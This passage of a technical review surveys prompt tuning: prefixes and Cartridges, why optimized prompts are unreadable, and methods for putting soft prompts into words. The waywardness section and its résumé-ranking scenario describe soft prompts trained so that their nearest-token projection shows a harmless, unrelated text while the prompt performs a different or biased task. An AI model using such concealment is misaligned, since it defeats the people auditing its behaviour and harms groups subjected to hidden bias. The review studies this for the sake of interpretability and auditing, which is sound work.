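Wang and colleagues describe a significant decline in the use of prefix tuning to adapt models to tasks, which they attribute to low accuracy and instability on large models. In their tests it did worse than LoRA on all three classification tasks, although *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* found the opposite for transfer between languages. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the prefix and the input competing for attention weights that must sum to one. They replace the prefix with a trained matrix and add its contribution after attention. With this change, LLaMA2-7B-Chat's accuracy on encyclopedia entries rose from 61.3 to 92.7 percent.

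Prefixes are now also used as substitutes for long documents. The KV cache grows with the length of the text. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, a 70-billion-weight LLaMA model needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. They train a much shorter prefix, called a Cartridge, to replace the document's keys and values.

Training the prefix to predict the document's own text did not work well. The model could recite the document but did poorly on other kinds of questions. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead had the model generate questions and answers about short passages. They then trained the prefix Z to minimize

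Σ KL( Pr(next token | passage, conversation so far) ‖ Pr(next token | Z, conversation so far) )

where KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. In other words, the model with the prefix should predict the same words as the model with the passage in its context.

On average, Cartridges matched the quality of answers based on the full text while using 38.6 times less memory, and the server could generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The method also works for texts that exceed the context window. One prefix replaced a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a model limited to 128,000 tokens. Training a prefix for an 8-billion-weight model takes about 30 minutes on eight high-end GPUs, so the method makes sense only for documents that people consult often.

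Combining Cartridges is harder. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that two separately trained Cartridges could work together without further training. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) loaded 20 at once, one for each patient in a set of medical records. Accuracy fell from 73.6 percent with only the relevant Cartridge to 26.0 percent with all 20, below the 37.5 percent the model got with no records. Training the Cartridges together, with irrelevant ones often present, raised accuracy with all 20 to 77.8 percent.

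Some documents also compress poorly. On financial reports full of tables, Hardalov and colleagues got 66.8 percent with the original text, 62.7 percent with a prefix half its length and 23.0 percent with a prefix one hundredth its length.

A Cartridge can also interfere with answers to questions unrelated to its document. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw little sign of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where accuracy fell only from 54.7 to 54.3 percent as they enlarged the prefix. With LoRA instead of a prefix, accuracy fell to 45.3 percent. But *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of behavior and found that Cartridges disturbed unrelated answers more than the full document did. Some responses attributed invented quotations to the document.

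Laguna and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which consist entirely of questions about the document. One of their remedies adds general questions and trains the Cartridge to reproduce the answers the model gives without any prefix. The other leaves the Cartridge unchanged and uses a small classifier to remove it when a question looks unrelated to the document. Both reduced the interference while keeping most of the benefit for questions about the document.

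## Why optimized text prompts are hard to read

Soft prompts and prefixes are lists of numbers, so people don't expect to read them. Discrete prompts consist of real tokens and could be ordinary sentences, but a search usually returns an incoherent string such as "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". Researchers have proposed several causes, and experiments that change one part of the search can test some of them.

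### An objective with no term for fluency

Because the objective does not reward fluency, the search is likely to return readable text only if such text scores best or is easy to find by chance. Finding it by chance is very unlikely. If we roughly assume that fluent text allows 20 plausible tokens at each position, only 3.2 million of the roughly 2.4 × 10²² five-token prompts possible with BERT's vocabulary would be fluent, or about one in 10¹⁶.

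AutoPrompt's way of searching could also be to blame, but RLPrompt produces similar strings without swapping tokens or using gradients from the model that performs the task. Deng and colleagues added a small trainable network to a frozen 82-million-weight version of GPT-2, which then writes prompts from left to right. A second model tries each prompt on labelled examples, and reinforcement learning adjusts the small network so that prompts with high rewards become more probable. For classification, the reward depends on the gap

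Pr(correct label) − highest probability of any other label

and gets a larger multiplier when the gap is positive, meaning that the answer is right. Deng and colleagues designed it this way because a simpler reward might favor strings that push every input toward one label, as adversarial triggers do.

RLPrompt's five-token prompts, learned from 16 training examples per class, averaged 75.8 percent accuracy on seven classification tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for hand-written prompts. But the best prompts were often gibberish. One prompt for rewriting reviews with the opposite sentiment was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

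### Starting from readable text

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, set up a search that was certain to have a readable solution. They had the chat model Vicuna write 100 responses to an instruction, such as "Describe the star formation process," and then searched for a prompt that made those responses as probable as possible. They scored each prompt by its KL divergence from the original instruction, which is zero when the two prompts give the same output probabilities.

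The search used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a successor to AutoPrompt that considers swaps at every position before making one. For comparison, GPT-4 guessed the instruction from the responses. For the example, it guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The optimized prompt had a divergence of only 4.4, but it was a garbled string ending in "stars efect".

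Over 100 instructions, GCG did about as well as GPT-4 when it started from arbitrary tokens, producing the closer match in 54 percent of cases. When it started from GPT-4's guess, it improved on the guess in 92 percent of cases but typically made it unintelligible. The search keeps the swap with the best score, even if that makes the sentence unreadable. It also stopped well short of the best solution, the original instruction, which had a divergence of zero. Because that instruction was in plain English, the search must be responsible for the garbling. With a labelled dataset, there is no guarantee that a perfect readable prompt exists.

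Many tokens are also fragments of words, and the search treats them like any others. RLPrompt found the string "imentariesariesaryary", which reached 80 percent accuracy on AG's News, a set of news articles on four topics, compared with 76.9 percent for hand-written prompts. Melamed and colleagues removed almost half of Vicuna's 32,000 tokens, keeping only those that appear in English text. The resulting prompts had fewer strange characters and matched the original instructions about as well. Foreign words and symbols therefore seem unnecessary, but English fragments can still combine into nonsense.

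### What the individual tokens do

Some tokens in these strings have no effect on the output. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used GCG to find 208 ten-token strings that each make the language model Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation. They then deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73 percent of the strings and removed about a fifth of all tokens. The search fills all ten positions even when eight tokens would be enough. Digits, punctuation, pieces of code and other non-linguistic tokens made up 47 percent of the deleted tokens and 24 percent of those that remained.

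They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common ones. Some tokens were fillers with hundreds of interchangeable substitutes, while others were keywords with only a few, often related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the continuation.

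Rakotonirina and colleagues got a similar result when they applied the deletion test to ordinary text. On average, they could remove 61 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia passages without changing what the model wrote next. The passages were about four times as long as the strings, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they show that a readable prompt can also contain many tokens that don't affect the model's output.

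Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, and this usually changed the output more for optimized prompts than for the original instructions. Their result is compatible with what Rakotonirina and colleagues found, despite the apparent contradiction. Half of the tokens that Rakotonirina and colleagues tested had 15 or fewer harmless substitutes out of 10,000, so an arbitrary replacement would usually do damage.

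The order of the tokens also matters. When Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues shuffled AutoPrompt's trigger tokens for CB, a small inference task from SuperGLUE, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 68.3 to 54.2 percent (*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, 2023). Shuffling a hand-written prompt lowered accuracy only from 95.1 to 92.7 percent. However, they had fine-tuned the whole model with the hand-written prompt, so the model could have learned the task well enough to make the prompt's wording unimportant.

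Melamed and colleagues compared how shuffling affects original instructions and their optimized counterparts, without changing any model weights. Shuffling disrupted the original instructions more in Pythia models, but with Mistral it disrupted the optimized prompt more in 75 percent of the pairs. Optimized prompts are therefore not always more sensitive to order than natural ones, but their order still matters, perhaps partly because shuffling separates fragments that belong together.

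### Words related to the task

Many learned prompts contain words that make sense for the task. AutoPrompt's string for the kind of music a person plays was "freaking genre orchestra fiction acid", and its string for professions included "musician turned". RLPrompt's prompts for sentiment often contained "absolutely", "downright" or "profoundly", while those for news topics contained "News", "Reports" or "Stories".

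Deng and colleagues tested some of these words on their own. With only "Absolutely" between a film review and the blank, RoBERTa reached 91.7 percent accuracy on SST-2. The hand-written prompt "It was ___" got 82.8 percent, and the optimized five-token prompts averaged 92.5 percent. One ordinary word was almost as good as the optimized prompts, but Deng and colleagues would probably not have thought of it without seeing them. "Downright" alone got only 80.6 percent, so a relevant word does not always work well.

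A word can improve a prompt for reasons unrelated to what it tells a reader. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) found that effective prompts are related to the topic of the task and also calibrate the prior probabilities of the label words. For example, if a model tends to fill the blank with "great" regardless of the review, a prompt that makes "terrible" more probable across all reviews can improve accuracy, though it might look irrelevant to a person.

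Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested how much information a garbled string can carry. They shuffled the words of a text, inserted exclamation marks, and used a gradient-guided search to alter the result until two models could reconstruct the original from it. Five other models then answered questions about the altered texts:

| Version of the text | Facts about invented entities | Easy math problems |
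|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54 | 27 |
| After the search | 80 | 54 |

The figures are average percentages of correct answers. The search recovered much of the information that shuffling had destroyed. The facts were invented, so the models could not have known the answers from training.

But much of the meaning came from words in the original text. A garbled version of a problem about starfish still contains "collected", "seastar" and "starfish with". When Duan and colleagues deleted tokens from the garbled math problems, deleting those from the original text generally changed the model's activations the most. The method worked much worse when they barred it from using these tokens. Their results show that models can make sense of noisy, disordered English, but are weaker evidence that apparently unrelated tokens have a hidden meaning.

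### Features that people do not use

Models process learned prompts differently from ordinary text. *Unnatural language processing* compares hand-written prompts with AutoPrompt's on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, using OPT-1.3b. AutoPrompt's prompts averaged 46.1 percent, compared with 28.8 percent for the hand-written ones, but their perplexity was about 30,000, compared with 400. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a higher value means the text is less predictable to the model.

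Hand-written prompts and AutoPrompt's prompts also activated largely different units in the model's feed-forward networks. Units typical of hand-written prompts responded mostly to well-formed English words. In OPT-350m, many of the units typical of AutoPrompt's prompts responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename". In the larger OPT-1.3b, more of them responded to ordinary words, and the two kinds of prompt shared somewhat more units, so the difference may shrink as models grow. It remains unexplained how units that respond to code help a model name the right continent.

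These features come from training. When the researchers ran AutoPrompt on copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights, the prompts scored 0 percent in nearly all cases. The features are not always specific to one model. Deng and colleagues used RLPrompt to train two-token prompts for GPT-2 Medium, then tested them on RoBERTa-large. The prompts reached 90.5 percent on SST-2, about the same as prompts trained on RoBERTa-large itself. Prompts often transferred less well than this, especially from large models to small ones.

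Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 prompts optimized for Vicuna to other chat models, and GPT-4 judged whether the responses fit the original instructions. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of the prompts, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Many of the prompts still contained key words from the instruction, such as "aerate soil", which explains some of the transfer.

### Attempts to make the prompts readable

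One way to encourage readable prompts is to add a fluency penalty. Melamed and colleagues minimized

−(1/n) Σ log Pr(dᵢ | p) − γ log Pr(p)

where p is the prompt, d₁ to dₙ are the responses it should make probable, and γ sets how much fluency counts. The penalty reduced the number of strange tokens but also made the match worse. Prompts found without it were closer to the original instruction in 70 percent of cases. Still, the penalized prompts beat GPT-4's guesses in 81 percent of cases.

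Another option is to limit which tokens the search can choose. Deng and colleagues restricted RLPrompt to the 20 tokens to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability at each position. On the review-rewriting task, this lowered the prompts' average perplexity from 254,000 to 82, and one of the new prompts was "I love my life (". But the score for preserving a review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Hand-written prompts, which are also readable, scored 64.2 with the same model, so readability alone cannot explain most of the loss.

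Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced PEZ, which uses gradient descent but always gives the model real tokens. It keeps a trainable vector p for each position, and a function Proj replaces this vector with the closest token embedding. The model receives only Proj(p), but the gradient calculated there updates p:

p ← p − η∇L(Proj(p))

In the earlier invented example, one step moves p from the current token's embedding, (0.2, 0.1), to (0.3, 0.05), which is still closest to the current token. PEZ keeps this new p, but the model still receives the same token, so the gradient on the same examples stays the same. After five steps, p reaches (0.7, −0.15), which is closest to candidate A at (0.9, 0.3), and the prompt switches to A. If PEZ instead replaced p with the closest token's embedding after every step, p would return to (0.2, 0.1) each time and the prompt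 would never change.

Projection rounds an optimized prompt to real tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that those tokens form sentences. In *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, Wang, Wang and Shang (2025) also argue that this kind of rounding causes instability. They instead optimize a probability distribution over prompts, which improved performance on classification and attacks.

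Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, planned to add a readability term to both PEZ and RLPrompt. They dropped the plan for PEZ because PEZ failed on BoolQ with T5-Small, scoring 38 percent, the same as with no prompt. Ordinary soft prompts scored 62 percent, which a model would get by always answering "yes". Apparently neither method learned the task, so the experiment is not a fair test of PEZ.

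With RLPrompt, Patel and colleagues rewarded low perplexity as well as accuracy. These are their results for five-token prompts on SST-2, using a small version of GPT-2:

| Reward | Example prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly | 81 |
| Accuracy and low perplexity | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely | 71 |
| Low perplexity only | Site Style Set Style : | 50 |

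The experiment shows a trade-off between accuracy and perplexity on one small model. Patel and colleagues describe it as a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance, though they acknowledge that perplexity may be a poor measure of readability. The second prompt is hardly more readable than the first, despite being 10 points less accurate. With 15 tokens, the search lowered perplexity by repeating "Site", "Manager" and "State", because repeated text is easy to predict.

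Other searches found prompts that were both fluent and effective. Shi and colleagues combined a fluency constraint with Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent that adds random noise to find varied solutions instead of just one. They used what they learned from these prompts to design a method for generating prompts from unlabelled data. This method beat strong baselines by an average of 7.0 points on three tasks. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (2024) presents another reinforcement learning method, which achieved higher rewards than RLPrompt on validation data from every dataset tested.

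### Whether the task requires unreadable text

The best prompt overall must score at least as well as the best readable one, because readable prompts are among the candidates. There are so many more unreadable strings that one of them will often score slightly higher, so even a perfect search might return nonsense. It also matters how much accuracy would be lost by choosing a readable prompt instead.

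Readable prompts sometimes score substantially lower than optimized ones. For the relation between people and their native languages, the clear template "The native language of [X] is [Y]" scored 74.5 percent with BERT, while AutoPrompt's "[X]PA communerug speaks proper [Y]" scored 84.9 percent. A better readable template may exist, but nobody has searched all of them.

In other cases, readable text does about as well or better. The prompt "Absolutely" scored within a point of RLPrompt's full strings, and the hand-written template for "capital of" beat AutoPrompt by more than 30 points. Prompts are naturally fluent when a language model proposes the wording. GPT-4's guesses matched the original instructions about as well as GCG's strings did when the search started from arbitrary tokens.

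Optimized prompts are therefore hard to read mostly because of how these methods search and what they optimize for, and most of the tasks tested do not require unreadable prompts. But a search that starts from a fluent prompt can still improve it if allowed to make it less readable, as GCG did for 92 percent of the prompts GPT-4 guessed.

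## Whether a soft prompt can be put into words

Anyone who wants to read a soft prompt first has to turn its vectors into text. The simplest method is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest. For a vector p, with eₜ for the embedding of token t,

projection of p = the token t with the smallest distance between p and eₜ

Some studies use straight-line distance, and others use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

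### What the nearest tokens look like

Lester and colleagues looked up the five tokens nearest to each vector in their trained T5 prompts. The five were usually closely related, such as "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", or "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors did not form such clusters. For BoolQ prompts, the nearest tokens often included "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may prepare the model for a certain kind of text.

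However, the nearest tokens did not form a readable sequence. In prompts of 100 vectors, several positions often had the same nearest token.

Vectors that started as the embedding of a label, such as "positive", often still had that label among their nearest tokens after training. This could mean that the prompt stores the possible answers, or just that the vector never came close to another token. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found strong evidence that the starting point matters in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026). They trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to make a frozen model imitate a version of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning. In prompts for six models, the starting token was still the nearest one for 84 to 100 percent of the vectors. Yet in five of the six models, the vectors had turned far from that token's embedding, with a median cosine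 similarity of 0.25 to 0.34 (an angle of 70 degrees or more).

Patel and colleagues point out that token embeddings are sparse in a space with so many dimensions, so a trained vector is likely to be far from all of them. It can then move a long way without its nearest token changing. But starting values do not fully explain which tokens end up nearest, because Lester and colleagues also found label words near vectors that started from random numbers.

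Another way to judge a projection is to use it as a prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) did this with soft prompts of one to three vectors that help a frozen vision-language model find objects in pictures. Replacing each vector with its nearest text token kept about a third of the improvement on six datasets. On two others, the replacement did worse than no prompt. The nearest tokens also stayed close to the starting token, a single space, so a person could learn little from reading them.

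### The waywardness experiments

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how misleading a projection can be. They searched for soft prompts that perform one task well but project to a text about something else. To find them, they added a second term to the usual loss:

ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − e(t)‖² / n

Here ℓ(p) is the task loss, e(t) contains the embeddings of the chosen text's n tokens, and the soft prompt p also has n vectors. The second term grows as the prompt moves away from the text. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary prompt tuning, while a large γ keeps the prompt very close to the text and makes it much less accurate. A value of 0.01 worked reasonably well for every task.

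Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and five classification tasks. The tasks were SST-2, AG's News, SST-5 (a version of SST-2 with five labels instead of two), Subj (classifying sentences as subjective or objective) and TREC (classifying questions by the type of answer they need, such as a person or a number). They chose 62 target texts unrelated to these tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They started training at the embeddings of the target text and averaged each result over three random seeds.

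The comparison prompt had the same length and starting point but was trained without the distance term. Overlap in the table is the F1 score for words shared by the projection and the target text.

| Task | Accuracy without distance term | Accuracy with distance term | Relative loss | Overlap with target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
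| AG's News | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subj | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| TREC | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

On four of the tasks, the prompts lost at most 2 percent of their accuracy and projected almost exactly to the unrelated text. An overlap of 94 percent usually means one word is wrong. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2 percent accuracy while projecting, word for word, to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, for SST-5, projected to a line of code that keeps a number within a range. The exception was TREC, where the overlap was lower and the loss slightly larger, perhaps because good soft prompts for TREC are hard to train in any case.

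When a projection did not exactly match the target text, the wrong word was sometimes a label. In one SST-5 prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and accuracy rose from 51.2 to 53.6 percent. Instructions for other tasks also reduced accuracy more than random sentences did on all five tasks. The text closest to a prompt may therefore have some effect on what the prompt does, but training can nearly always overcome it.

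Very short prompts were harder to match to a chosen text. The overlap was below 60 percent with four vectors, but with 14 or more the projection was nearly perfect and the loss of accuracy was small.

The relative loss also shrank as models grew. On SST-2, it fell from 1.2 percent for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to 0.2 percent for the largest, with 1.5 billion. This trend comes from one task and one family of models, all small by current standards.

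Khashabi and colleagues then wrote five accurate descriptions of each task and used them as the target texts. If soft prompts worked by expressing the task in something like words, good ones should have been easier to find near a correct description than near an unrelated text. But the average relative loss was about the same, at 1.6 percent for correct descriptions and 1.4 percent for unrelated texts.

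### Why so many prompts share one projection

Nearest-token projection divides the space of vectors into regions, one around each token. Each region contains infinitely many vectors, all of which project to the same token.

To prove this, let d be the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other embedding. Any vector less than d/2 from the token is more than d/2 from every other token, so it projects to that token. In the earlier invented AutoPrompt example, the current token is at (0.2, 0.1) and the nearest other token is 0.73 away. Every vector within 0.36 of the current token therefore projects to it, including (0.3, 0.05), where one step of gradient descent took the soft prompt. The argument works for any measure that obeys the usual rules of distance, so switching to another such measure does not solve the problem.

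The size of the regions doesn't fully explain the variety of effects, because all the vectors in a region could have had the same effect on the model. Khashabi and colleagues attribute the variety to the model's depth. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, and each later layer can amplify small differences between vectors. The smaller losses in larger GPT-2 models are consistent with this, since those models have more layers. But they also have longer embeddings, and no experiment separated the effect of depth from that of embedding length.

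The same fact is a problem for methods that train vectors to find readable prompts. If a search rewards a soft prompt for both its accuracy and the fluency of its projection, the soft prompt can score well on both even when the projected text has nothing to do with the task. PEZ avoids this problem because the model receives the projected tokens themselves, so the search measures their accuracy.

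### A résumé-ranking prompt

Khashabi and colleagues describe a scenario in which this could do harm. A company sells a soft prompt that makes a language model rank résumés by applicants' qualifications. Whether or not the company intends it, the prompt also makes the model rank members of a minority group lower. To reassure its customers, the company shows them the prompt's projection, a harmless description of the task. The customers try the prompt on a few résumés, but none come from the affected group, so they don't notice the bias.

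The company would not have to forge the published text, since it really is the prompt's projection. With the distance term, the company could even choose the text in advance. The experiments did not include a discriminatory prompt, but they showed that a projection can describe a completely different task from the one the prompt performs. Hiding a bias within the right task should be no harder.

The results show that a soft prompt's nearest tokens are not enough to establish what it does. These prompts began at the misleading text and the loss kept them close to it, so the results do not show that ordinary training produces such misleading projections. They also do not rule out accurate verbal descriptions of soft prompts. Khashabi and colleagues leave open whether a better method exists or whether soft prompts are inherently impossible to explain in words.

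### Asking the model

One alternative is to have the language model describe its own soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes a small test of this. Each of the four soft prompts had ten vectors and made a 2-billion-weight model add or multiply a list of numbers without any written instruction. When the researchers asked the model to elaborate on a soft prompt alone, it produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. Projection didn't reveal the task either, because all 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol.

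The answers improved when the numbers 53 and 93 followed the soft prompt, as numbers had in training. When asked what the task was, the model replied with a question about the sum of the two numbers. But the soft prompt already makes the sum a likely continuation when two numbers follow it, which may be enough to produce such a reply. The descriptions were also unreliable. With the soft prompt for adding one-digit numbers, the model got 96 percent of the sums right but often described its task as completing a sequence.

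Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, developed a more elaborate method called InSPEcT. It transfers activations from one run of the model to another:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the activations at every prompt position in one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few unrelated tasks with their labels, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". End it with a row of x's, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
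3. Run the model on this second prompt, replacing the activations at the x's in some layer with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If the activations contain a description of the task, the model should write it out in the same format.

Ramati and colleagues tested InSPEcT on three Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using the same five tasks as Khashabi and colleagues. They trained 12 soft prompts per task, each with 7 to 56 vectors. The best descriptions were accurate and named every label. One read "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", and another read "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" Longer and more accurate soft prompts generally had better descriptions. Ramati and colleagues left TREC out of the results because both the prompts and their descriptions were poor.

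The example tasks in the second prompt might have supplied some of the content, so Ramati and colleagues also tried an empty prompt and a string of meaningless Latin. The model still produced relevant labels, but they were jumbled together with other text. The examples therefore seem to provide mainly the format.

Labels missing from InSPEcT's descriptions also pointed to classification errors. For SST-5, the descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". With the soft prompts in these cases, the model classified 50.1 percent of "terrible" reviews as "bad" and only 43.1 percent correctly.

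In another test, the second prompt was a question about which features the soft prompt used to classify sentence pairs from SNLI. The words most strongly tied to one label appeared in the model's answers from early in training. With the soft prompt, the model tended to choose a label too often when a word tied to it appeared in these answers, but showed no such bias on average when none of the words did. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the data included repeated measurements of the same ten prompts during training, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. This is still the result most relevant to the résumé case, because the method revealed something about how the soft prompt produced its classifications.

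A serious weakness of InSPEcT is that it requires choosing a layer to copy from and a layer to copy to, and a model with 32 layers has 1,024 such combinations. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report that most combinations produce nonsense and that finding a good one takes about 25 minutes per task on a high-end GPU. The search also has to compare the output with the correct description, which is not available for an unknown prompt. When they chose the layers using one set of soft prompts and applied InSPEcT to new ones, it recovered none of the labels in their classification datasets.

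### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a model to translate soft prompts into text. They used LoRA to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the soft prompts were for, on pairs of soft prompts and written descriptions. Each soft prompt had 20 vectors.

This required soft prompts for thousands of tasks. One translator was trained on 90% of a set of 5,500 artificial classification datasets and tested on the rest. Each dataset had five related labels, such as "star", "comet", "galaxy", "planet" and "nebula", with 100 generated sentences per label. The translator was trained to output the list of labels. A second translator was trained on 539 more varied language tasks with written instructions and tested on 96 others.

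On new classification datasets, the first translator named 80 percent of the correct labels. Its F1, which also accounts for wrong labels, was 0.68. The second translator's descriptions scored 0.238 on ROUGE-L against the true instructions, while InSPEcT's scored 0.143.

The researchers also used the second translator's descriptions as prompts. They generated ten for each task, kept the one that worked best on training examples, and scored the model's answers on test examples with ROUGE-L. The average score was 0.22, about 32 percent of the soft prompts' 0.70. InSPEcT's descriptions retained 13 percent of the soft prompts' score. The translator's descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task in 84 percent of cases, and at least as well as the true instructions in 25 percent. Without the selection step, their average score was 0.18.

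Even a perfect translation might not have retained much more than 32 percent, because the true instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks. The soft prompts had learned from hundreds of examples what the answers should look like, and the written instructions apparently convey little of that.

Some translations were wrong in ways a reader could not detect. The second translator described the SST-5 prompt as one that sorts sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. For Subj, it gave the right labels but misidentified the texts as Amazon food reviews. The first translator turned a prompt for "gps", "lidar", "braille", "sonar" and "radar" into "model, google, braille, echolocation, sonar".

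The first translator also described some poor prompts very well. One prompt classified only 41 percent of its sentences correctly, yet the translator listed all five labels: "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow". Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a prompt may contain the right instructions but the model fails to carry them out. Another possible reason is that the labels in each dataset are so closely related that a translator could recover one or two and guess the rest.

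The biggest limitation for the résumé case is that the descriptions in the training data state only what a task is, not how the soft prompt performs it. If a prompt sorted résumés by an illegitimate shortcut, the translator would have learned to describe it as sorting them by qualifications. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only what a task is, and propose training on tasks made of known steps so that a translator could learn to name them. They tested translators for only one base model, and a different model would probably need its own.

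### How to test a description

Patel and colleagues distinguish a description that people can understand from a faithful one, which captures what the soft prompt does. They propose three measures of faithfulness for projections: how far the vectors are from the tokens, how much the model's outputs change when the tokens replace the vectors, and how much its task performance changes. The waywardness experiments undermine the first measure, because a soft prompt can be close to a text and still do something else. Equal performance is not enough either, since two prompts with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so comparing outputs is the more demanding test.

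In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on single vectors. They added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model, and trained only that word's embedding. In the training examples, the word filled the blank in requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer", and the answers had a certain property, such as flattery. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, replaced the word in the requests with the model's description, and measured how far the answers shifted toward that property. In the table, 0 is the model's usual behavior and 100 is the level in the training answers.

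| Property of the answers | Trained word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusing to answer | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Using "like" often | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Average of all seven properties | 92 | 83 | 39 |

On average, the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the trained word, but the one for frequent use of "like" failed to reproduce most of the effect. These trained words are also easier to describe than most soft prompts, because each takes the place of an adjective in an ordinary sentence.

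A description can pass this test and still mislead people. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

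Conversely, a description can be true but fail as a replacement for the soft prompt. Zhang and colleagues studied a soft prompt for math that makes a model question its intermediate results. It raises the probability of words like "But" and "Check", and lowers that of "So" and "Thus". On 100 new questions, the soft prompt closed 86.8 percent of the gap between the model's next-word probabilities and those of the version trained by reinforcement learning. A written instruction to question and check each result closed only 2.1 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for a neutral instruction to read carefully and answer. Substitution alone can't show whether checking is a small part of what the soft prompt does or the model responds less strongly to the written instruction than to the vectors.

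Tests also need a control without the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* had the vision-language model describe the objects in its training images with the soft prompt present, then condensed the descriptions into a written instruction. The instruction scored 12.5 on a 100-point measure of detection accuracy, as good as the best automatic search for text prompts. But the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all of the success came from describing the images.

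A more convincing test would use a description to predict behavior that its writers had not yet observed. Ramati and colleagues propose changing a description, converting the new version back into a soft prompt and checking whether the model's behavior changes to match, but they have not done this. The résumé prompt allows a simpler test. If it ranks applicants by their qualifications, two résumés that differ only in signs of group membership should get the same rank, and a customer can check this without examining the prompt's vectors.

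## Whether optimized prompts draw out knowledge or add it

When an optimized prompt gets a correct answer from a frozen model, the model may have stored that answer during its original training, or the prompt may encode a pattern from the examples used to optimize it that makes the answer easy to guess. Only the first case is elicitation, which means drawing out what a model already knows.

### The lower-bound argument

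Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model could fill in the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". Some templates worked better than others for the same relation, so they treated the score as a lower bound on the model's knowledge. They compared a failed prompt to a database query for "is-working-for" that returns nothing because the relation is stored as "works-For". Jiang and colleagues argued that better prompts give a tighter bound, and Shin and colleagues concluded from AutoPrompt's scores that BERT contained more facts than earlier tests had shown.

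Let K be the set of facts a model has stored and C(p) the set it completes correctly with prompt p. The argument assumes that

C(p) ⊆ K for every prompt p

If this assumption holds, the prompt with the most correct answers gives the best lower bound on the size of K. Lucky guesses break the assumption even for hand-written templates, because a model can guess that someone with an Italian name was born in Rome. Learned prompts may also break it, because the search uses known facts to choose the prompt, so the prompt itself may carry information about the answers.

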